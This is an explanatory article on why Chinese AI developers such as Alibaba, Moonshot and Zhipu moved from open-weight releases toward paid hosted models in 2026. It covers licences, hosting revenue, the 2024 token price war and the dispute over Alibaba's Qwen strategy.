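# Why Chinese AI labs turned from open weights to paid models in 2026

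## Open weights, hosted models and who is paid for each

For about two years, several Chinese AI developers let anyone download language models close to their best, usually for free. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team and a number of others released their leading new models only as paid online services, without making the model files available. The financial press and specialists on Chinese technology attributed this to a need for revenue. But over the following months, some developers kept publishing their models while asking large resellers to pay. Alibaba released the files of its largest model in August, then returned to a closed model in November.

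Who gets paid when somebody uses a model depends on what the developer has published, the licence, and whose chips run the model.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training, the long and expensive computation in which the model learns from text, sets their values, and the finished model uses them to turn an input into an output. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further for a special purpose, without dealing with Moonshot.

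A model has open weights if anyone may download the file that contains them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that this release is irreversible, because copies already downloaded cannot be recalled even if a website removes the file. A developer that turns from open to closed can therefore close only its next model, which must compete with the last open one.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers. The customer's software sends text through an interface, the API, and receives text back. The company bills by the token, a unit of text that Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* equates roughly with one word. If the company never publishes the weights, the model is closed. Open-weight models can also be hosted, and most of their developers host them and charge for the service.

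Open weights also provide less than open source, though the Chinese companies and the press use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects that weights alone leave out the training code and data, so outsiders cannot reproduce or properly audit the model. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the code, the weights and all the training data that the developer can lawfully share, with a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Qwen and DeepSeek models are also open-weight in this sense, as Lü (吕, 2026) explained in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

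The missing data and code matter little to who gets paid. They make it harder for a rival to train the next model, but they don't stop it from selling access to this one.

### From free use to nothing published

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that are fully open. These levels measure access but not price, which *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats as a separate choice. In the paper's economic model, a company that builds a service on another developer's AI earns θ for each unit of use, pays the developer a fee w, and keeps θ − w. Openness lowers the company's cost of adapting the AI but does not change w. A developer can therefore charge for a model even after publishing everything needed to run it, or charge very little for a model it keeps entirely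 private.

Chinese developers have used several combinations of weight licensing and paid hosting. The most generous uses a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows free commercial use of the weights. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the weights are under the MIT licence, and Zhipu sells its own hosted version at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Zhipu keeps the training data private.

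A lab that uses a conditional licence also puts the weights online, but requires large commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence applies this requirement to companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Interconnected, a blog on AI and technology, remarked that this threshold covers almost every cloud platform. An ordinary company can still download K3 for its own staff for free.

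Developers can also sell access to a model before they release its weights. Moonshot put K3 on its own service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. Alibaba (2026) announced the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and promised the weights for the following week, and they appeared on August 13. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that Moonshot put that model on sale on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5. Each gap was less than two weeks, but it made the developer the only seller while curiosity about the new model was highest.

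A developer can also publish its smaller models and keep its flagship, the most capable one, on its own servers. The small models attract users and goodwill, and customers who need the best model have to pay for it. Alibaba used to withhold the weights of its Max models, the top of the Qwen range. According to Lü, Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights it released. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead sells the current Grok and publishes some older versions.

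Some developers publish no weights. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way, and customers can buy them only from Anthropic or from hosts it has approved.

### The companies

Three of the Chinese developers also rent out computers. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen models and owns Alibaba Cloud, which leases chips to other companies and sells Qwen by the token. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video generator and sells computing through its Volcano Engine division. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and runs Tencent Cloud. All three had large, profitable businesses before they trained a language model.

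The other four labs have no big cloud business and depend mainly on their models for income. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Zhipu the GLM series. MiniMax makes language and video models, and sells API access and consumer apps that run on them.

The two groups have financial ties. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Fortune (2026), so Alibaba has invested in a company whose models compete with its own Qwen models.

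### A bill for $3,200

Suppose a customer sends a model 1 billion tokens of contracts and emails to summarise each month and gets 200 million tokens back. At $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the input costs $2,000 and the output $1,200, for a monthly bill of $3,200. These figures are invented, though the prices are not far from what Zhipu charges. If the model's weights are open under a permissive licence, the customer can choose where to spend that money.

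| Where the model runs | Who receives the money | Who bears the cost of the chips | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | $3,200 |
| A third-party host | The host | The host | $0 |
| Chips the customer rents | A cloud company, by the hour | The customer | $0, unless the developer owns the cloud |
| Chips the customer owns | Nobody, by the token | The customer | $0 |

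Third-party hosts for GLM-5.2 are easy to find. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to sellers that suit the customer, lists several and will pick the cheapest if asked. Mistral, a French developer that sells its own models, has hosted GLM-5.2. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) describes the service as GLM-5.2 without modifications. The MIT licence does not require Mistral to pay Zhipu for hosting the model.

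The table shows revenue, not profit. Suppose the chips and electricity for this customer cost $2,000 a month. A developer that serves the model itself keeps $1,200, which has to cover the cost of training and its researchers' pay. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company passes on most or all of the $2,000, and the cloud company gets paid whether or not the developer makes a profit. Alibaba can be both the developer and the cloud company, in which case it receives both sums.

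A host has no training costs to recover. It can charge $2,200, clear $200 and be content. The developer then has to match that price, and see its own margin fall from $1,200 to $200, or lose the customer. So a permissive licence can cost a developer money even on the customers who stay. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, the economists whose study Eastwood reports, expect this outcome in general: openness "enables inference at only the cost of compute power", with competition of the kind found in commodity markets. (Inference is the running of a finished model.)

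Other providers do not always undercut a lab's price immediately. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 and $15. The licence may have discouraged undercutting, or a model of that size may be expensive to run, but one day's prices are not enough to tell which.

By charging hosts, a developer could earn most of what it would make from hosting the model itself. The highest share that Lü reports for Moonshot's agreements is 30 per cent. On a bill of $3,200, the developer would receive $960 without paying for any chips, compared with the $1,200 it would clear as the host. The outside host would clear $240.

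Customers can sometimes avoid these bills by running a small model themselves, but the largest models are very expensive to run. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require at least twenty Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, twenty chips cost about $28,800 a month. The customer in the example could buy the same billion tokens of input and 200 million of output from Moonshot for $6,000. Analysts cited by Outlook Business also thought that few users would run K3 on their own machines. For the developer of a model this size, other hosts are therefore a much bigger threat than customers who run it themselves, which is presumably why the K3 licence is aimed at hosts.

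### Wide use and little income

An open-weight model can therefore be widely used and earn its developer almost nothing. Some of that use involves no token sales at all. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built an in-house model for its factories on top of domestic open-weight models, and AI Singapore built one for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, gives both examples and argues that openness need not mean giving up commercial returns, since companies can still sell hosted access, agent platforms and fine-tuning. That is true, but once the weights are released, other companies can sell the same services.

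The best figures on the gap between use and revenue come from companies that route requests between customers and models. Nagle and Yue found that open models handled about 20 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and brought in about 4 per cent of the revenue. Vercel, an American company, runs a similar gateway for software developers and tracked four labs that serve their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. In July 2026 they had 36 per cent of the tokens and 8.6 per cent of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of spending for August. By October the share of tokens had passed 70 per cent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

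Vercel's customers are not a typical sample of the world's companies, because they are software developers who can switch models by changing one line of code. Vercel also values every request at the list price of the lab that made the model, so the 8.6 per cent is an estimate of the tokens' value at list price rather than a record of what any lab was paid.

The figures do show that open-weight tokens are cheap, which is a separate problem from hosts collecting the money. Closing the weights addresses the hosting problem, but customers still don't have to pay more if another lab's open model will do the job. In July 2026, according to Fortune, a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek, $4.40 from Zhipu and $15 from Moonshot, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. A Chinese developer that closed its flagship still had to compete with those open models.

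Developers can release a model's weights and still charge well above the lowest prices. Vercel attributed more than 90 per cent of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending to Moonshot and Zhipu, whose new models sold in volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. However, Moonshot's K3 was on sale for sixteen days that month, and the company had not yet released its weights for the first eleven.

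## Why Chinese labs gave their models away, 2023 to 2025

A lab that publishes its weights under a permissive licence lets other companies sell its work, so it needs to benefit in some other way. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese labs had little that foreigners would pay for, because their models were worse than the best American ones, but plenty of people would try them for free. Alibaba released its first Qwen model in August 2023. By giving their models away, the labs won users and attention around the world in 2023 and 2024, according to *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

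Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024, and the search company Baidu favoured closed models for years. Most of the large Chinese developers released the weights of major models only in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

### Cheap tokens at home

Selling access to models in China became a poor business in May 2024, when DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V2 and offered it for 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens. That was roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. DeepSeek could afford this because it had redesigned the model to use less memory and computation. While a model writes a reply, it keeps a record of the preceding text in memory, and V2's record took up 5 to 13 per cent of the usual space. V2 also used only some of its weights for each token.

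Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then cut its flagship's price to match DeepSeek's, and other big companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, also cut their prices. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek still made a small profit at its price, while the big companies had much higher costs and ended up subsidising their customers.

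The price war reduced what a lab lost by publishing its weights. The lab with the $3,200 customer loses $1,200 a month when another host takes over, but it loses nothing if competition has already pushed the bill down to the cost of the computing. Liang also thought labs lost little by being open, because rivals would soon catch up with any closed model. He said open source and published papers "do not cost us anything".

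### Customers who avoid Chinese servers

Zixuan Li, who manages Zhipu's overseas API business, said in an October 2025 interview that American companies generally won't send their data to a Chinese company's API. The interview appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*. These companies may run a Chinese model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks, but only if the weights are available. If Fireworks sells Zhipu's GLM model to an American bank that would never have bought from Zhipu, Zhipu loses no revenue and gains a user.

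American hosts also had chips, which Chinese labs were short of because of US export controls. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the labs published their weights partly so that overseas cloud companies could run the models and the labs could put off building their own expensive computing clusters.

Attention in America helped sales in China too. Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans post about AI, Li said, and Chinese companies care about a model's reputation abroad. Zhipu neglected its reputation abroad at first because it expected to sell directly to Chinese businesses.

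Some Americans did pay Zhipu, and Li said they accounted for half of its overseas revenue because they tended to buy the more expensive subscription plans. So the refusal to use Chinese servers seems to have been mainly company policy, which individual programmers could ignore. Li hoped to attract 5 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and thought even that would be a huge market. Zhipu first had to become better known to them. In October 2025 it had about 20,000 followers on X, compared with around a million for DeepSeek.

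### Staff and outside developers

Open release helped smaller labs hire researchers when larger companies could offer higher pay. ByteDance and Alibaba pay more and get the first choice of candidates, according to Li. Liang offered researchers recognition instead. Liang said that researchers get a sense of achievement when others build on their ideas, and that a company earns respect by contributing openly. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer, told the newsletter AI Proem that open release keeps researchers' names attached to their work and makes it easier for them to change jobs. That attracts staff, but it must also help rivals poach them.

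The labs also got engineering work for free. Within 24 hours of Moonshot publishing Kimi K2 in July 2025, outside developers had adapted it to run on Apple computers and compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. In a blog post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in translation, a Moonshot engineer wrote that the company didn't have enough people to do this itself. The engineer also thought that openness forced the lab to make a better model, because anyone can test a published model on its own, while a company that runs a closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and special-purpose workflows behind one name.

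Outsiders make far more versions of open models than the labs do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It covered 189 official releases and 1,792 models that other people had derived from such releases. Many of these are probably useless to the original developer, but a lab can look through the scores and copy what worked.

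### After R1

Alibaba had been publishing the weights of its Qwen models for more than a year when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, later described a "holy cow" moment at the company, whose engineers cancelled their Lunar New Year holidays to catch up. ARPU's *Why Alibaba Is Giving Away Its Advanced AI Models for Free* presents the release of open Qwen models as Alibaba's response to R1. R1 may have made Alibaba more committed to publishing weights, but it can't have been the reason the company started.

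R1 had a clearer effect on the others. Li said Zhipu learned from R1 that a lab could become famous by giving away its model and still earn money from its API. Li described this as a way to "expand the cake" before taking a bite. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes similar changes at other companies. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Tencent first put DeepSeek's model into its own products, then from May 2025 published more of its own models for images, video and 3D. ByteDance released selected models and datasets but continued to compete mainly through its apps.

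Moonshot opened K2 to win back attention and keep up with DeepSeek, according to Chen in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. A Moonshot engineer gave reputation as the first reason for opening K2, which would have attracted much less discussion as a closed service. Once DeepSeek had given away R1, a competitor with a closed model of similar quality had to explain why anyone should pay for it.

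DeepSeek also published figures that made openness look profitable. In February 2025 it calculated that if every token were billed at R1's full price, an average day's use would bring in $562,027, more than six times the cost of running the service. Its real income was well below that because its website and app were free. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* mistakenly treats the theoretical sum as money that R1's API earned.

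### Free models and paid computing

A company that owns a cloud has one more reason to give models away. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, more people buy them and ink sales rise, so an ink company may benefit from making printers as cheap as possible, even free. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002, and it became known as "commoditising your complement".

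Alibaba gave models away to sell more computing. Tsai said at a conference in Singapore in March 2025 that when models are free, anyone can build applications with them (Alibaba, 2025). Each application needs chips for as long as people use it, and most companies would rather rent chips than buy them. Some will rent from Alibaba Cloud. Giving Qwen away earns Alibaba more than selling a closed version would if the extra profit on computing is larger than the model sales it gives up.

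Tsai defended the policy at the University of Hong Kong on November 5, 2025, in front of nearly 1,000 people. According to the university's own account, HKU (2025), he argued that the true measure of AI's success is how widely people use it, rather than how sophisticated the models are. Heiwai Tang, the business school professor who moderated, asked how Alibaba made money by being so generous. "We don't make money from AI," Tsai replied, meaning the models. He compared the cloud to a hotel, saying that customers could build their own place to stay, but most would rather rent a room and pay extra for room service.

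How much a lab earns from giving models away depends heavily on whether it owns a cloud business. The research firm Omdia puts Alibaba Cloud's share of the Chinese market at about 36 per cent. If free models led Chinese companies to spend another $100 million on rented computing, divided among providers like existing spending, Alibaba would take in about $36 million. At a profit margin below 10 per cent, it would keep less than about $3.6 million. A start-up without a cloud business would get none of this, even if its own model had created all the demand.

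Tsai accepted that start-ups were in a worse position. In Dubai in early 2026 he said that companies that only develop models find it hard to earn money from open ones, while "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google can also sell computing. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) supports this with the cloud division's 34 per cent revenue growth in the September quarter of 2025. But cloud companies also rent chips to customers who use other models or no AI at all, so the growth rate doesn't show how much Qwen contributed.

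Zhipu's customers often asked Li what they would be paying for, since they could run the same model themselves. The company had to offer something beyond the weights, such as faster responses, web search or a subscription that let programmers stop counting tokens. Li thought this was fun, but it is a harder way to make money than renting out chips that customers need anyway.

The argument has gaps even for Alibaba. Amazon's cloud and sellers on OpenRouter also offer open Qwen models. McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* directed readers who didn't trust Chinese servers with sensitive data to American hosts. The foreign companies that insist on open weights are therefore among the least likely to rent computing from Alibaba. They still add to Qwen's reputation, but they pay Amazon or another host.

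Alibaba can also rent chips to people who run somebody else's free model. Li said that Chinese companies that wanted a model on their own chips usually asked for DeepSeek, and that anybody could install it for them. A cloud company benefits from good free models whoever trains them, so the argument doesn't explain why Alibaba should pay to train its own. Alibaba may benefit from designing Qwen, its chips and its cloud to work together. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, argued that developers who start with Qwen on their own machines need cloud computing when they build a product for customers. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, accepts that this use brought business directly to Alibaba Cloud, but the cloud's growth figures don't separate developers who came through Qwen from everyone else.

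### A billion downloads

The policy worked if its aim was to get people to use Qwen. Alibaba says Qwen passed one billion downloads on Hugging Face by January 21, 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models from America, China and Europe, counted 2.04 billion downloads across all of them by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. If the two counts are comparable, at least 661 million of Qwen's first billion downloads came after March 2025.

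Download counts are a poor measure of use, though. A company that downloads Qwen once and runs it for a million customers adds one to the total, while an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year. People who use Qwen through a hosting service aren't counted. Alibaba also charges nothing for the downloads.

The number of derivative models shows that people used the files. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, and more than 200,000 if it included everything tagged with Qwen's name. It counted 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Alibaba reported more than 180,000 derivatives by October 31, 2025, but may not have counted them in the same way. *The ATOM Report* found that China's share of all new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, while the European Union's fell from a peak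 of 58 per cent to 4 per cent. These figures may count a quickly made compressed copy the same as a model that a company uses every day.

The best evidence of actual use comes from token counts and research papers. On OpenRouter, Chinese models rose from 2.8 per cent of open-model tokens to more than 70 per cent in 14 months, according to *The ATOM Report*. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists chose for research on language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22 per cent used Qwen, which made up about half of all the open-weight choices. Qwen's share among businesses may be quite different, because researchers have good reason to prefer open weights, which let them inspect and alter the model.

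### Praise from Beijing

The Fortune article argues that private companies turned to open weights because they were short of hardware, not because of a government plan. The timing fits, as Chinese officials began to praise open source after the labs had some success with it.

By early 2026 "open source" had become a political slogan. The outline of China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, approved in March, calls for better open-source systems without connecting them to AI. Zheng Yongnian, a public policy scholar, wrote in People's Daily that China's whole path of modernisation was "open-source", meaning that other countries could learn from it and adapt it.

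The government offered little money to go with the praise. ChinaTalk's article on the closures found that funds for open-source development had not appeared, and that the state preferred to spend on chips. Labs benefited indirectly from public investment in data centres and from university programmes that encouraged students to contribute to open projects, but neither made up for the revenue labs lost by publishing their models. Liang reportedly told investors in 2026 that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade them that DeepSeek would look after their money.

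### What Alibaba kept closed

By July 2025 Alibaba had published models of many sizes, for text, images and sound, but it was keeping the largest ones for paying customers. Its own statements made it sound more open than it was. That month Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", as reported in China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

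The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists open-weight models in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and two "proprietary" models, Turbo and Plus, which customers could use only through Alibaba Cloud. Five of the open-weight sizes had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion and 72-billion versions had Alibaba's own licences.

The Max models followed in January 2025. An Alibaba Cloud article by Liu calls Qwen2.5-Max the company's "latest proprietary" model and directs customers to its cloud platform and chat service. In September, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* introduced the team's largest and most capable model so far, which had more than a trillion weights and again could not be downloaded. Jordamøn calls Qwen3-Max Alibaba's first major model without open weights, but Qwen2.5-Max had come out eight months earlier. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms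 that Alibaba had offered the Max line only through its API and chat app from the start.

Alibaba's Wan video models went from open to closed within a few months. Alibaba published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and in August 2025 it mentioned Wan 2.2 among its recent open releases (*BABA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). In September 2025 it released Wan 2.5 only through the API. More than 100 developers backed a request for information about Wan 2.5's weights, Jordamøn reports, but Alibaba had not released them by April 2026. Wan 2.6 and 2.7 were also closed.

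| Alibaba model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, seven sizes | 2024 | Open, under three different licences |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus | 2024 | Closed |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3, first models | April 2025 | Open |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | July 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Wan 2.5 (video) | September 2025 | Closed |

In October 2025, Li mentioned, as if it were common knowledge, that Alibaba opened some models and kept others closed to sell them. Users of its language models had little reason to complain, because the open ones were about as good as the closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* gives a score of 142 for the closed flagship and 143 for an open-weight model that Alibaba had released two months earlier.

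## Alibaba's cloud business and the dispute over Qwen, to April 2026

Because Alibaba's open models were about as good as its closed ones, customers had little reason to pay for Qwen itself. Around April 10, 2026, the Financial Times reported in *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* that Alibaba was turning to models it could charge for. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead and a leading advocate of its open releases, had already left over disagreements about strategy.

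### The Financial Times article

According to the Financial Times, Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by leasing GPUs, the chips that train and run models. Selling access to models by the token, known as model-as-a-service (MaaS), brought in only a small share of cloud revenue, and intense competition kept its margins low. Alibaba wanted a larger share of customers' AI spending and planned to get it by selling proprietary models and building AI into its shopping services.

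It wasn't clear that open models helped the cloud business. Senior managers pressed Lin over the resources spent on training them, particularly after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the lunar new year that beat Qwen at coding. Lin left, as did Hui Binyuan, a coding researcher. Zhou Jingren, until then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took charge and was expected to align model development with the cloud division's revenue goals.

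Much of this rests on people the newspaper did not name, and some of it has no stated source.

| Claim | Source the newspaper gave |
|---|---|
| Disagreements over strategy led senior Qwen staff to leave, and Zhou took control | Two unnamed people and a staff memo |
| GPU leasing brought in most AI-related cloud revenue | None |
| MaaS was small and had low margins | None for the claim itself, though Duncan Clark, a consultant, said much the same |
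| People inside Alibaba worried that open models had no clear route to revenue | Several unnamed people |
| Managers pressed Lin over the cost of open models | None |
| Lin's team cared too much about open source and benchmark rankings | One unnamed person familiar with Alibaba's strategy |
| Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas | The same person |

Alibaba declined to comment, and nobody in the article speaks for Lin. The claim about pressure on Lin comes just after a claim attributed to several unnamed people, so it may have the same sources. The person who criticised Lin's team also praised Zhou as capable and in control, which sounds like management's side of the argument.

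### Where the cloud revenue came from

Alibaba doesn't publish a figure for GPU leasing, but its accounts allow a rough check. *March Quarter 2026 Results and Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Results* (2026) gives the cloud division's revenue as 41.6 billion yuan, about $6 billion, including sales to other parts of Alibaba. AI-related products brought in 8.97 billion yuan, or 30 per cent of revenue from outside customers. Li Wenyao (李文瑶) reported in *吴泳铭:投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台,阿里未来三年再创业* that the share was just over 20 per cent the previous summer.

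Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the first revenue figure for models on an earnings call on May 13. According to VectorShift's transcript, he said annualized recurring revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) from "model and application services" had passed 8 billion yuan. That included some software subscriptions. AI-related products as a whole were bringing in about 36 billion yuan a year, so models and AI software made up roughly 22 per cent of AI revenue, and less than 7 per cent of what outside customers paid the cloud division. Most of the rest of the AI revenue probably came from renting out chips. The Financial Times was therefore right that MaaS was small, and probably right about leasing.

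MaaS was smaller still when the article came out. In April Alibaba told staff to increase token revenue fivefold before the end of May, and they did so half a month early, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Establishes "Token Factory" to Accelerate "Shovel-Making" Efforts* (2026). If that target covered the same revenue as Wu's 8 billion yuan, the early April figure was about 1.6 billion yuan, or little more than 1 per cent of external cloud revenue. The two definitions may well differ, so this is only a guess at the scale.

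The claim about low margins is harder to reconcile with what Alibaba told investors in May. Wu said that MaaS inherently has a higher gross margin than renting out infrastructure, and the version of his remarks that Alibaba Cloud (2026) published refers to the "high-margin profile" of model and application services. Prices may explain part of the difference. Alibaba had recently raised what it charged per token, and Wu said customers were still queuing for access because the company couldn't meet demand. The Financial Times was describing a business only just emerging from the price war that DeepSeek had started in 2024.

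Accounting probably explains some of it as well. Gross margin is the revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers. It normally doesn't subtract research costs, including the cost of training new models. Alibaba reports much of its spending on Qwen outside the cloud division, in a segment called "All others", which lost 21.2 billion yuan in the March quarter. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, attributed the loss mainly to greater investment in technology, including foundation models and the Qwen app. So Alibaba could earn a good gross margin on every token and still lose a lot of money on Qwen.

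### Renting chips and selling tokens

When Alibaba leases a GPU, it earns the same hourly rent whatever the customer runs on it. With MaaS, Alibaba keeps the chip, loads a Qwen model onto it and sells the output. If the rent would be $2 and the chip produces tokens worth $3 in a busy hour, the customer is in effect paying $2 for the chip and $1 for the model. Alibaba also gains when its engineers get more tokens out of the same chip, which Wu said they were doing every quarter. Under a lease, the customer would get that benefit.

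The drawback of selling tokens is that an idle chip earns nothing, whereas a customer who leases a chip pays for it even overnight. At these invented prices, selling tokens earns more than renting out the chip only if the chip is busy more than two-thirds of the time. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) puts the use of Alibaba's scattered AI resources at about 50 per cent during the lunar new year. At that rate, a chip would earn $1.50 an hour from tokens, less than the rent. By May, Wu was telling analysts that not one card was idle, which made MaaS much more attractive.

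MaaS customers can also find it harder to leave Alibaba. A company that rents chips to run an open model can copy the model's files to Tencent Cloud or ByteDance's Volcano Engine and keep using it there. If it has built its software around a closed Qwen model, it can't take the model with it, so it has to choose another one, rewrite its prompts and test everything again.

That advantage mostly disappears if Qwen's weights are open, because a competing cloud can sell the same model. Open weights mattered little while Alibaba earned its money from leasing chips, but they became a problem once it wanted to charge for the model.

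MaaS doesn't require Alibaba to close its models, though. Alibaba's platform, Model Studio, also sells access to other developers' models, which Alibaba only hosts, and Wu described China's AI start-ups as "partners rather than competitors". In May most of the platform's revenue came from Alibaba's own models, but customers could switch to a rival's open model whenever it did the job better.

### What agents changed

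Alibaba had sold tokens for years without earning much from them. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, made token sales worth competing for.

A person who asks a chatbot a question might send 500 tokens and get 500 back. At $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, that costs less than half a cent. An agent that fixes a fault in a program reads the code, makes a change, runs a test and reads the result, and at each step the model has to take in the accumulated text again. If the agent takes 50 steps, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, it uses a million tokens of input and 25,000 of output. That costs $2.15, more than 500 times as much as the question. (The numbers are invented, and many providers give a discount on text the model has already read.)

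Wu thought agents would also change which budget the money came from. On an earlier call, on March 19, he said that companies had traditionally spent only about 5 per cent of their revenue on cloud services and software, but were now beginning to treat tokens as a cost of production or research, according to the transcript from VectorShift. He had reason to be optimistic in front of investors, but token consumption on Model Studio had risen sixfold in three months.

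According to Caixin, Alibaba had concentrated on computing and open source, assuming that it would profit as the whole market used more tokens. The agent boom upset that assumption because programming was one of the first jobs that companies gave to agents, and Qwen3.5, Alibaba's new model family, was worse at it than the start-ups' models. Alibaba could still rent chips to the start-ups' customers, but it would earn nothing from the models they used.

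### ByteDance sells tokens

The Financial Times reported that ByteDance had built its cloud sales around token consumption. Alibaba's large share of China's cloud market would be less useful if customers stopped renting chips and bought tokens from a competitor such as ByteDance instead.

By the end of March 2026, ByteDance's Doubao models were handling more than 120 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as a month earlier, according to Wallstreetcn. The total probably includes ByteDance's own apps, so it isn't a measure of sales. But unlike Alibaba, ByteDance could offer business customers a connection to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Wallstreetcn reported that ByteDance's sales teams had a sense of "easy victory" when negotiating with clients.

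ByteDance also had more consumer users than Alibaba and was spending more. Caixin reported that Doubao had 145 million daily users during the lunar new year holiday, compared with 40 million for the Qwen app, and that ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 was nearly 150 billion yuan, compared with Alibaba's 124 billion. The gap in staff was wider. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (2026), a translated report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, puts the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people and ByteDance's model team at close to 2,000, though Caixin puts ByteDance's at 1,500. Lin's team was trying to keep up with this far larger one while also releasing hundreds of open models.

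### The new year and Lin's resignation

Alibaba began its lunar new year campaign for the Qwen app on February 6, 2026. It spent 3 billion yuan on the promotion, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026), and encouraged people to order food and book travel by talking to the app. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports that about 140 million people had their first AI-driven shopping experience this way by the end of February.

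Qwen3.5 also came out in February. Alibaba sold a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, and published the weights of other models in the family over the following weeks. The programmer Willison (2026) called the open models "truly remarkable" in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, so poor quality was not the complaint about them. On March 2, the team released four more open models, small enough for devices such as phones.

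Lin submitted his resignation the next day. He wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen," and gave no reason. Yu Bowen, who ran Qwen's post-training (later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems), resigned on March 4, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Several younger researchers reportedly resigned the same day. Hui Binyuan had already left in January.

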